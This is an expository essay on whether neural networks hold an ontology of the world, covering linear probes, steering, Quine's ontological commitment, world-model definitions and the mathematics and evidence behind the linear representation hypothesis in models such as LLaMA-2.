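# Do neural networks contain an ontology of the world? The linear representation hypothesis and the evidence for it

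## Vectors inside a network, and what would make them an ontology

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. The numbers that determine those steps are called the network's weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, so that the outputs improve. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody writes into them what a cat is or that Paris is a city. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into what such models learn, points out that people specify only how the models learn.

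That research is called interpretability, and one of its basic findings is that very simple arithmetic on a network's internal numbers can often recover properties of a text and the things it describes, such as whether a noun is plural or whether the text is about an animal. This raises the possibility that the network has an ontology, a definite stock of objects, kinds, properties and relations that it uses to model the world. Barez and colleagues list "the ontology question" among the field's open problems. Much of the disagreement depends on what "ontology" means and on what exactly researchers have found when they find something inside a network, so this section starts with the numbers.

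### From text to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) follows the prompt "New Orleans is in" through one. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each. A vector here is an ordered list of numbers, thousands of them in a real model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "Orleans" can take in information from "New", and the vector at "in" can take in information from every word before it. Then a multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position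 into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

Neither step throws away the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it:

h(new) = h(old) + attention update + perceptron update

The running vector h is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so many researchers treat it as a resource that the layers share, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. As a result, a piece of information may be present at several layers at once, and changing it may require changes in more than one place.

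### Three dimensions instead of thousands

Suppose that activations had only three entries, and that a model produced the following activations for four words at some layer. The last two columns come from arithmetic explained below.

| Word | Activation | Dot product with (2, 1, 2) | Dot product with (−2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 2, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| cars | (−3, 6, 0) | 0 | 18 |
| cat | (3, 3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
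| cats | (−1, 7, 2) | 9 | 18 |

No single entry separates the animals from the vehicles. The first entry is 3 and −1 for the animals and 1 and −3 for the vehicles, and the other two entries overlap as well. Taking the dot product with the vector (2, 1, 2) does separate them. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For "cat" it is 3·2 + 3·1 + 0·2 = 9, and for "car" it is 1·2 + 2·1 − 2·2 = 0. It measures how far the activation extends along the line through the origin and (2, 1, 2), which is called a direction. The vector's length does not matter, because (4, 2, 4) would double all the scores and sort the words just as well.

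Each word's vector in the table is (1, 2, −2), plus (2, 1, 2) if the word names an animal, plus (−4, 4, 2) if it is plural. Vectors that a network adds when a feature is present, like (2, 1, 2) and (−4, 4, 2) here, are called representation vectors. All the sums of multiples of these two form a plane through the origin, which is a two-dimensional subspace of the three-dimensional space. In a real model, a subspace can have any number of dimensions up to that of the full space.

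This literature uses the word "feature" inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, to directions and to parts of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces some of the confusion to not separating a vehicle (the internal pattern) from its content (what the pattern stands for), a distinction philosophers routinely draw. In the example, the feature "is an animal" is content, and the direction of (2, 1, 2) is its vehicle.

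A researcher doesn't know in advance which vectors the network adds, but can collect activations for many words, label each word by hand as animal or not, and fit a linear probe. The probe is a set of weights and a threshold, chosen so that the weighted sum of a word's activations is above the threshold for animals and below it for everything else. Weights of (2, 1, 2) with a threshold of 4.5 classify all four words correctly, but so do weights of (3, 1, 2) with a threshold of 5. This suggests that a probe can succeed without matching the vector the network adds. The probe is also not part of the network. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

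An intervention changes the activation while the network runs. For example, adding the animal vector (2, 1, 2) to the activation for "car" gives (3, 3, 0), the activation for "cat". If the model then continues the sentence with whiskers instead of engines, the later layers depend on that direction. Adding a chosen vector in this way is called steering. Now suppose the later layers only choose between "is" and "are", by taking the dot product of the activation with (−2, 2, 1). Singular words score 0 and plural words score 18. Adding the animal vector doesn't change any score, because (−2)·2 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 0. A probe can therefore identify animals perfectly even though the later layers don't use that information. Li and colleagues describe this more generally, saying that the internal space may divide into two parts, with the information in one part and the rest of the network using only the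 other.

### Quine's test

Ontology is the philosophical study of what exists. The most influential method for working out what exists according to a given theory comes from W. V. Quine's 1948 essay "On What There Is", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* explains it at length. Quine's method is to translate the theory into predicate logic, where "there are elephants" becomes ∃x Elephant(x), "for some x, x is an elephant". The theory is committed to whatever must be among the values of x for it to be true. A theory containing ∃x Elephant(x) is therefore committed to elephants, though not to any particular elephant. For Quine, the sentence "some elephant is grey" does not commit a theory to greyness as a further thing in the world.

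Quine's test is hard to apply to a network, which is not a set of sentences and has no variables to inspect. The test also applies only to interpreted theories, so someone would first have to settle what the network's numbers stand for, which is much of the dispute. A subtler problem seems more instructive: a direction for "animal" looks like a predicate. It corresponds to "Elephant" in ∃x Elephant(x), not to the x. Quine distinguished a theory's ontology from its ideology, the concepts it can express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two are largely independent, and a theory can be committed to things of a kind for which it has no concept. By Quine's standard, someone who finds ten thousand directions like the one for "animal" has found a large ideology, but would still need to show that the network keeps track of individuals to which the predicates apply.

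### A mapping and a reasoner

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use "ontology" more loosely, for the objects, categories and actions over which a mind reasons. They care about it because a network's concepts may fail to match those in which people state their goals. A post on a forum for alignment researchers turns the loose usage into a formula. Let F be the whole system, from input to output. The system has an ontology if F splits into two functions,

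F(x) = R(O(x)),

where O maps the raw input into some internal space and R, the reasoner, maps that space to an output. The post places no conditions on O, since any re-description of the input will do, good or bad. It places a strong one on R, which must correspond one-to-one with some process that looks like symbolic reasoning, for instance a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilistic dependencies between them. On a loose reading it is enough that some such pair reproduces the system's behaviour. On a strict reading the split must occur in the computation itself: there is a step k such that everything up to k computes O and everything after it computes R.

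The post's author doubts that trained networks meet either version, and offers two alternatives. There may be no split. The later layers consist of the same kind of machinery as the earlier ones, and they may keep filtering rather than draw conclusions from features assembled by a certain layer, as people picture. Abstractions would then be scattered throughout the network. Or there may be many splits, with different pairs of O and R whose internal spaces do not correspond to each other, or several candidate values of k. If every k works, calling one of the stages "the ontology" is uninformative.

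The first doubt has some force for transformers, because every layer reads and updates the residual stream, so there is no obvious point where description stops and reasoning starts. Commenters on the post were less worried. Some thought an approximate theory of mind could still be useful, and one argued that an ontology is mostly a matter of how an agent factors its models, which a formula with a single cut doesn't show.

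Li and colleagues keep the cut and give up the reasoner. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room. A camera turns the room into an image, the first part of the network turns the image into an activation, and a simple function g turns the activation into a position on a floor plan. A person could also look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan directly. If both routes always lead to the same mark, the activation contains a model of the room. In symbols, with W for the world, α for the camera, f₁ for the first part of the network and φ for the person's way of simplifying the room, the condition is

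g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w of the world W,

in practice to a good approximation. Both g and φ have to come from a class of simple functions fixed beforehand, such as linear ones for g; otherwise g could do all the work and the condition would be empty. With this definition the threat of many splits loses most of its force, because nothing prevents layer 10 and layer 20 from both containing the floor plan. The price is that the definition leaves open what the rest of the network does with the plan.

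### Stock, state and belief

Li and colleagues define a world model, which differs from an ontology. In chess, the ontology consists of pieces, squares, colours, and relations such as one piece attacking another. A world model adds the current position and the rules for how a move changes it. A belief is narrower still, such as the belief that moving the queen to f8 wins. Two players can share the whole ontology even if one of them misremembers the position, and they can still disagree about the move when they agree about the position.

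Definitions of a world model differ in how much they include. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, a world model usually includes both the state of the environment and how actions change it. Li and colleagues require only the state and leave the effects of actions to later work. They also require the model to be inside the network. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without error by using a stored table of move sequences, but they see no use in saying that such a program models the game.

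Beliefs need more than concepts, as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If a researcher finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the researcher knows the whole proposition, the system might believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. An ontology belongs with the standing kind. In the toy example, the activation (3, 3, 0) is a temporary state for a single word, while the vector (2, 1, 2) marks animals in every state of the model. Only lasting facts like the latter could make up an ontology.

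### Five premises

The case for answering "yes, networks contain an ontology" runs through five claims, which people on both sides tend to run together.

1. Presence: a network's activations carry information about the things its input describes.
2. Use: the network's own later computation depends on that information.
3. Structure: the information has the form of kinds, individuals and relations between them.
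4. Definiteness: there is a fact of the matter about which features the network has, whatever tool a researcher uses to look for them.
5. Aboutness: the features concern the world, and not merely the text.

Carrying information about something is a weak condition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it using mutual information: a state R carries information about z when I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) is greater than zero, where H is entropy, the average surprise at seeing which value a variable takes. A map of Toronto meets that condition for the city's streets, but also for the inks in stock at the factory that printed it. A network would meet it for practically anything. Li and colleagues therefore call a model inside a network "learned" only if an equally simple function could not compute it directly from the network's input, and "emergent" only if an equally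 simple function could not compute it from the output, since the task itself would then have forced it to appear.

High probe accuracy can also mislead researchers about which information is present. Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy the first of four standards for a belief-like representation, and they describe a case in which accuracy alone was not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though the probes had been trained on some other negations. The probes were detecting something that coincided with truth only on the original sentences.

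Most authors also require that the network use the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein, who include use among their standards, imagine a test in which the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" is pushed towards falsehood to see whether the model starts recommending a newspaper for the rain. Yetman requires the state to play a causal part in robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that small changes in the circumstances do not upset. This requirement rules out the ink. Li and colleagues treat use as optional and call the cases that have it "causal world models", so on their definition a network can contain a world model that has no effect on its output. That definition is reasonable for setting up an experiment, but it seems too weak as an account of a network's ontology, because it would allow an ontology of kinds that an observer could extract but that the network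 itself never uses to model anything.

The structure premise distinguishes an ontology from a set of unrelated labels. *Dog* and *animal* must be related so that classifying something as a dog supports the inference that it is an animal, an example from *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence is similar but applies to beliefs. A method that reads off a model's confidence in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and", and should give the same answer when the order changes. But kinds, individuals and relations follow the structure of sentences, and Chalmers would not insist on that structure. A mouse has a map-like representation of places and a bee senses its surroundings, and these states can be true or false of the world without having anything like a subject or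 a predicate. Anyone who counts such maps as ontologies will find the structure premise too strict and will want it to allow spatial layouts too.

Opinions differ most over definiteness, or whether a network has one correct list of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, takes features to be fundamental units, comparable to the cells of an organism, that cannot be broken down into simpler factors. If that is right, there is one correct list. The toy example shows why there might not be. Two features, *animal* and *plural*, reproduce all four activations from a common starting point, but so do four features, one for each word. The activations alone don't determine which list is correct. We could choose the shorter list, but we would need a reason to think that the network's ontology is the shorter one.

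Herrmann and Levinstein would readily give up this premise. Their remaining standard, uniformity, requires that truth be represented and decoded in the same way across subjects from cities to arithmetic. They call this requirement pragmatic, meant to make the representation useful to people studying the model, and they expect what counts as uniform to change as the tools improve. All four of their standards come in degrees. Some philosophers go further and reject definiteness for human ontologies too. According to quantifier variance, no single ontological language describes the world best, so we could hardly expect a network's ontology to be definite.

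That leaves the question of aboutness. Yetman argues that language models have representations but deliberately stays neutral on whether these represent the wider world or only features of text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that a mapping between internal states and external ones does not establish that the model represents the external ones, since differently built models can share a geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input. What would establish it depends on one's theory of representation, and disciplines differ on this. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares four disciplines, declines to propose a single definition and uses the neutral term "internal states". A common requirement is that the state can misrepresent. Yetman rejects the philosopher Harding's version of this requirement as too strong. Misrepresentation is supposed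 to explain failure as representation explains success, but a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will still work for a driver who stays on them.

### The thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Elsewhere he limited these beliefs to three: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody predict the machine's behavior or repair it. For a thermostat it is legitimate but not very useful, because we can look at the wiring. Chalmers grants the thermostat a representation of the current temperature and a goal, though perhaps not propositional attitudes in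 the ordinary sense.

An old-fashioned thermostat meets most of the five premises. The bend of its metal strip carries information about temperature. The device uses that information, since the bend switches the furnace on and off, and we can intervene by pushing the strip with a finger. Its states are more clearly defined than those of any language model because an engineer designed them. They are about the room rather than a text about rooms, though one could object that they are only about the temperature of the strip. But the thermostat lacks structure. It has one quantity, divided into three ranges, with no individuals for the ranges to apply to and no relations between them.

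Definitions at this end of the scale therefore depend mostly on structure, which some people would rather not require. In one reply to the forum post, ontology meant only telling one thing from another. By that standard, a light sensor whose output voltage goes high above a certain brightness already has an ontology with two kinds in it, and the only question left about a language model is how complicated its ontology is.

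## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

In the toy example with four words, the step from "car" to "cars" adds (−4, 4, 2), and so does the step from "cat" to "cats". This makes cars − car + cat exactly (−1, 7, 2), the activation for "cats". The linear representation hypothesis grew out of the discovery that vectors in real networks behave a bit like this. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig studied the vectors that language networks had learned for single words and found that king − man + woman lands near queen. The step from "man" to "woman" seemed to be a direction for gender that worked for other words too.

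### Analogies and their flaw

Such regularities are usually tested with analogies of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?" For "France is to Paris as China is to ...", a program computes China + (Paris − France) and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The network passes if that word is "Beijing". Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

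Most studies excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) allowed them, using a standard set of analogies in 14 categories. In a question such as "man (a) is to woman (a*) as king (b) is to what?", the word nearest to the result was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

Excluding the input words from the possible answers makes the test easier than it looks. If "bananas" is the closest word to "banana" after "banana" itself, adding almost any small vector to "banana" will give the right answer. Linzen found that returning the nearest neighbour of b, without using the other pair, solved 70% of the plural puzzles, and that subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45%. Accuracy was 69% on puzzles that went from US cities to their states but 17% on puzzles that went from states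 to cities, although the second offset is just the first one reversed. Still, in one set of word vectors, using the offset solved 60% of the puzzles overall, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour alone.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out what the test really measures. Write o_a for the offset a* − a, and o_b for b* − b. Leaving vector lengths aside, the score of the right answer is

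(b + o_a)·b* = b·b* + o_a·o_b + o_a·b

Only the middle term compares the two offsets. In a popular set of word vectors trained on Google News, the first term, the similarity of "China" and "Beijing", was the largest.

Offsets can be roughly parallel without encoding a relation. If all the countries sit in one region of the space and all the capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the arrow from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues compared the true offsets with offsets between shuffled pairs. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that two true offsets are more alike than two shuffled ones, so a score of 0.5 means that the pairing makes no difference. Several standard sets of word vectors showed consistent pairing on a larger test with forty relations. This distinction is more useful for the question of ontology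 than the headline accuracy, because separate regions for countries and capitals amount to two kinds, and only consistent pairing is evidence of a relation that connects Paris to France and not to China.

### Subspace, measurement, intervention

The name "linear representation hypothesis" became common much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They attribute the increase to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. That statement does not specify what it takes for a feature to be a direction.

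Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three interpretations of "linear representation" in the literature that no one had shown to be equivalent. In the subspace interpretation, the differences between the vectors for paired words, such as woman − man and queen − king, all lie along one line. In the measurement interpretation, a linear probe can predict the value of the concept. In the intervention interpretation, adding a suitable vector changes that concept and leaves others alone.

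Their definitions apply at the very end of a language model. Let λ(x) be the activation after the last layer for a text x, and let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of a word y, a fixed vector that the model keeps for each word it can output. The probability of the next word is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every word y′ in the vocabulary. This formula is the softmax.

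Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change in isolation, such as male → female or English → French. They specify each concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The pairs for male → female include (king, queen), (man, woman) and (roi, reine). Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Male → female and English → French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two. English → French and English → Russian are not separable, since a word cannot switch to both languages at once.

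The subspace reading now has an exact form. A concept W has an unembedding representation γ_W if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W. The link to measurement takes one line. In the ratio of two probabilities the softmax's sum cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ_W,

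where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So γ_W is itself a linear probe: its dot product with the activation gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to scale, and the same direction works for "reine" over "roi". In one respect it is better than a probe fitted to examples. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a fitted probe for gender could pick up on French, while γ_W comes from pairs that differ in nothing but gender.

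For intervention, the pairs are whole contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". These should change the probability of W without changing the probabilities of any separable concept Z once W is given. If all such pairs of activations differ along one direction λ_W, then

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

Adding c times λ_W to the activation therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" steadily as c grows, and doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" over "king". Both theorems are short because they follow almost directly from the definitions. They don't show that the differences between real word pairs point in the same direction, which has to be tested empirically.

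### Why training does not fix the angles

A concept has two vectors, γ_W for reading and λ_W for steering. Pairs of contexts that meet the conditions for λ_W are hard to find, so it would help to compute λ_W from γ_W. People also compare concepts by the angle between their directions. Both tasks need an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to any two vectors and so determines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one example. More generally, any symmetric positive definite matrix M defines an inner product γᵀMγ′ between vectors γ and γ′.

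Training doesn't pick one out. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, and replace the model's vectors as follows, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A:

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x)

The new score of a word is (A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ + β) = λᵀγ + λᵀA⁻¹β. The extra term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions.

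This change can alter the angle between two concepts. Suppose A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and β is zero. The concepts γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (0, 1) are at right angles, and an activation λ = (2, 3) gives them scores of 2 and 3. After the change, the concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation is (2, 1), and the scores are still 2 and 3. The angle between the concepts has dropped from 90 to 45 degrees, but the model's output is the same, so we can't use it to determine which angle is the real one.

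Park and colleagues therefore add their own requirement that causally separable concepts be orthogonal, or at right angles. They call an inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product. If M defines such an inner product, the vector Mγ_W has a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with every separable γ_Z. These are the conditions on λ_W, and only one direction satisfies them if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. Mγ_W is therefore the steering vector, up to length, which connects the subspace, measurement and intervention readings.

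It remains to find M. Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts in a d-dimensional space. Scale their vectors to length 1 under M and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality then means GᵀMG = I, the identity matrix, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. That is no use in practice, because it would take thousands of concepts to fill in G. The way round is an assumption about vocabulary: if we draw a word at random and learn that it is French, we learn next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated when γ is the vector of a random word. Putting in λ_W = Mγ_W gives

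γ_Wᵀ M Cov(γ) M γ_Z = 0,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, a table of how the entries of the unembedding vectors vary together across the vocabulary. So GᵀM Cov(γ) MG has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Since GᵀM = G⁻¹, it follows that Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹, and therefore

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Anyone with the model's weights can compute this, but setting D to the identity is a choice. Orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries. This leaves d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues admit that they have no principle for choosing them. Their choice stretches the space until the vocabulary is spread equally in all directions, which is called whitening.

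### Kings and queens in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 entries. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs, including verb → past tense, country → capital, male → female and four pairs of languages. Every word had to be a single token, which excluded "princess" because the model splits it in two.

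For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences extended much further than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was thing → part, with pairs such as (bus, seats). A bus has many parts, so the failure may be due to the word list as much as the model. A bigger problem with the successful results is that the random pairs were drawn from the whole vocabulary, not made by matching countries with the wrong capitals. One would therefore expect the same result for country → capital if capitals merely occupied a region of their own, which is the possibility that Fournier and colleagues had introduced shuffling to exclude.

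To test measurement, the researchers used random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French → Spanish direction, computed from word pairs like (année, año), separated the two languages, but the male → female direction did not. To test intervention, they collected 15 openings that the model would continue with "king" and added the steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W at increasing strength. The male → female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" unchanged. After "Long live the", the most likely word was "king" at strength 0, and the top five at strength 0.4 were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman".

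These interventions change the activation after the last layer, so they can affect only the choice of word. They confirm that the unembedding vectors have the geometry the theorems require, but they are not evidence that earlier layers use a gender direction.

Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, except for blocks of related concepts such as verb forms. Some of that block structure follows from arithmetic, since the step from "add" to "added" is the sum of the steps from "add" to "adding" and from "adding" to "added". A stronger objection is that near-orthogonality is expected even by chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made this point in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* against later work by Park's group, whose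 orthogonality results they call trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. In the forum version of their article, they show that even random, untrained unembedding vectors have the same geometry after whitening.

The objection seems right about the near-orthogonality, but it doesn't apply to the alignment of word pairs, which random vectors would not show. There is also some evidence that the choice of inner product matters. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product did almost as well as the causal inner product, apart from some concepts such as frequent → infrequent, which it placed close to many unrelated ones. In Gemma-2B, the dot product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still worked.

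### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give definitions that apply to any layer, and they separate two claims that people have often treated as one. Let z be the list of a text's feature values, such as how much it is about cats and how happy it is, and let f be the activation. Linear representation is the claim that

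f = Az,

where the columns of A are the representation vectors. The activation is a sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Linear accessibility is the claim that there is a matrix B with

Bᵀf ≈ z,

so that each feature has a probe vector, a column of B, whose dot product with the activation returns the feature's value to within a small error.

Suppose the representation vectors are a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3 has the activation 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). The probes b_cat = (1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1) recover both values exactly, giving 5 − 3 = 2 for cat and 3 for happy. The features don't interfere with each other's readings, even though their representation vectors are only 45 degrees apart, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector (b_cat·a_happy = 0 and b_happy·a_cat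 = 0).

Mixing up the two kinds of vector gives wrong results. If we use a_cat as a probe, we get 5 instead of 2, because it also picks up happiness. If we steer with b_cat, the activation becomes (6, 2), which reads as cat 4 and happy 2. Adding a_cat instead gives (6, 3), which reads as cat 3 and happy 3, as intended. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns each probe into the matching representation vector, so it plays the same role in this example as Park and colleagues' M.

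The angle between a feature's representation vector and its probe can be much wider. Garg and colleagues start with a nearly orthogonal vector for each feature, then add a multiple of one shared vector to all the representation vectors and the same multiple of another shared vector to all the probes. If that multiple is 3, a feature's representation vector and its probe have a cosine of about 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9. With enough dimensions, every probe still reads its own feature correctly. If all the vectors have length 1, accurate reading forces each probe to line up with its representation vector, so this can't happen. In general, though, a small angle between two representation vectors is poor evidence that a network treats two features as similar.

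Neither claim implies the other. Three features can be represented linearly in two dimensions by vectors 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present at a time, we can identify it by finding the vector with the largest dot product with the activation. But that comparison is not linear, and no three linear probes can recover all three values, because BᵀA has rank at most two and so cannot be the three-by-three identity matrix. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility also takes more dimensions than linear representation in general. Conversely, a linear probe can read z exactly from the first entry of the activation (z, z²), but as z varies, the activation isn't a multiple of any fixed vector.

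The linear representation hypothesis is informative about a network only if there is an independent restriction on what counts as a feature. For example, we might require that features be properties people can recognise, or that only a few be present in any text, as methods such as sparse autoencoders assume. Without such a restriction, we could count z² as a second feature to keep the representation linear. We could even take the entries of the activation themselves as the features and the identity matrix as A, and then f = Az would hold for every network.

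### A family of claims

The odd-looking cat and happy vectors are an ordinary case written in different coordinates. In the original coordinates, cat = (1, 0) and happy = (0, 1), the probes are the same two vectors, and the activation is (2, 3). Applying the matrix A from before, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), to every activation changes the representation vectors to (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the activation to (5, 3). The probes that still give 2 and 3 are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are the old probes multiplied by A⁻ᵀ.

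Yao, Li and Liu build a general argument on this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (September 2026). When an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, a displacement (a difference between activations or a steering vector) changes from v to Av, while a probe changes from w to A⁻ᵀw. Researchers store both as lists of d numbers and often treat them as the same kind of thing. But in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that holds under every invertible change of coordinates is the useless one that turns every probe into zero. An inner product supplies a useful rule, but that rule holds only under rotations, reflections and shifts. If only direction matters and not length, it also holds under rescaling of the whole space.

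On their view, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. To state one of them, a researcher must specify which changes of coordinates count as only redescribing the representation, what kind of object the claim is about (a displacement, a probe, a line or a subspace), how to compute that object, and what property it is supposed to have. The "group" in the title is the set of permitted changes of coordinates. A claim is stronger if it holds under more of these changes.

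| Permitted changes of coordinates | What survives them |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Constant offsets, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Also angles between directions, and so cosines and orthogonality |
| Rotation and reflection, plus a shift | Also lengths, distances and the strength of an intervention |

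A probe that reads a feature accurately is evidence that the feature is linearly accessible, but not yet that adding the probe's weights to an activation will change the feature. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector also depends on the choice of inner product. Even within a single study, evidence for different claims can be treated as evidence for one. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a vector connected with a language model refusing requests. They added it to activations at its full length, and separately projected its direction out of them, where its length doesn't matter. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each experiment but think the joint conclusion is stronger than either supports.

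Sometimes the network's design determines which changes to its vectors leave its behaviour the same. In the attention step, the network computes a query vector and a key vector for each position, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. In the basic design, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose preserves these dot products, so the network behaves exactly as before. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different angles between their keys. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so angles there may still be meaningful.

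Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one network with one set of weights, and that its angles are facts about that network. But they reply that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the angles recur when the network is trained again. Even a striking pattern is a bad candidate for part of a network's ontology, or how it divides up the world, if the pattern depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Their argument leaves much of the evidence intact, including accurate probes and consistent offsets.

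### What would refute it

In a 2024 forum post, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features networks use are directions, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several, such as the circles in which some language models arrange the days of the week. A circle can still fit the strong version if features may be subspaces as well as single directions, because the circle lies in a plane. Most of the literature relies on the weak version, which is hardly a hypothesis any more, since one good example makes it true and no counterexample can refute it.

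Lee and colleagues propose replacing the slogan with claims about one feature at a time. A researcher must name the model, the place in it, the feature and the set of inputs, and set an error tolerance in advance. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear probe, with a constant added, predicts its value with an average error within that tolerance. Garg and colleagues call this accessibility. That the model uses the representation is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention. Claims this specific can be shown to be false, and so can the other papers' versions of the hypothesis once they are tied to a particular model and feature.

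| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| All word pairs for a concept differ along one direction | The true pairs are no better aligned than random ones; if the concept is a relation, no better than shuffled ones |
| Activations are sums of representation vectors for a fixed list of features | Adding "cat" to a happy text changes the activation differently from adding "cat" to a neutral one, with all other listed features held constant |
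| A linear probe can read the feature | The best linear probe misses the tolerance on new texts |
| The model uses what the probe reads | Changing it does not change the output in the way that a change in the feature would |

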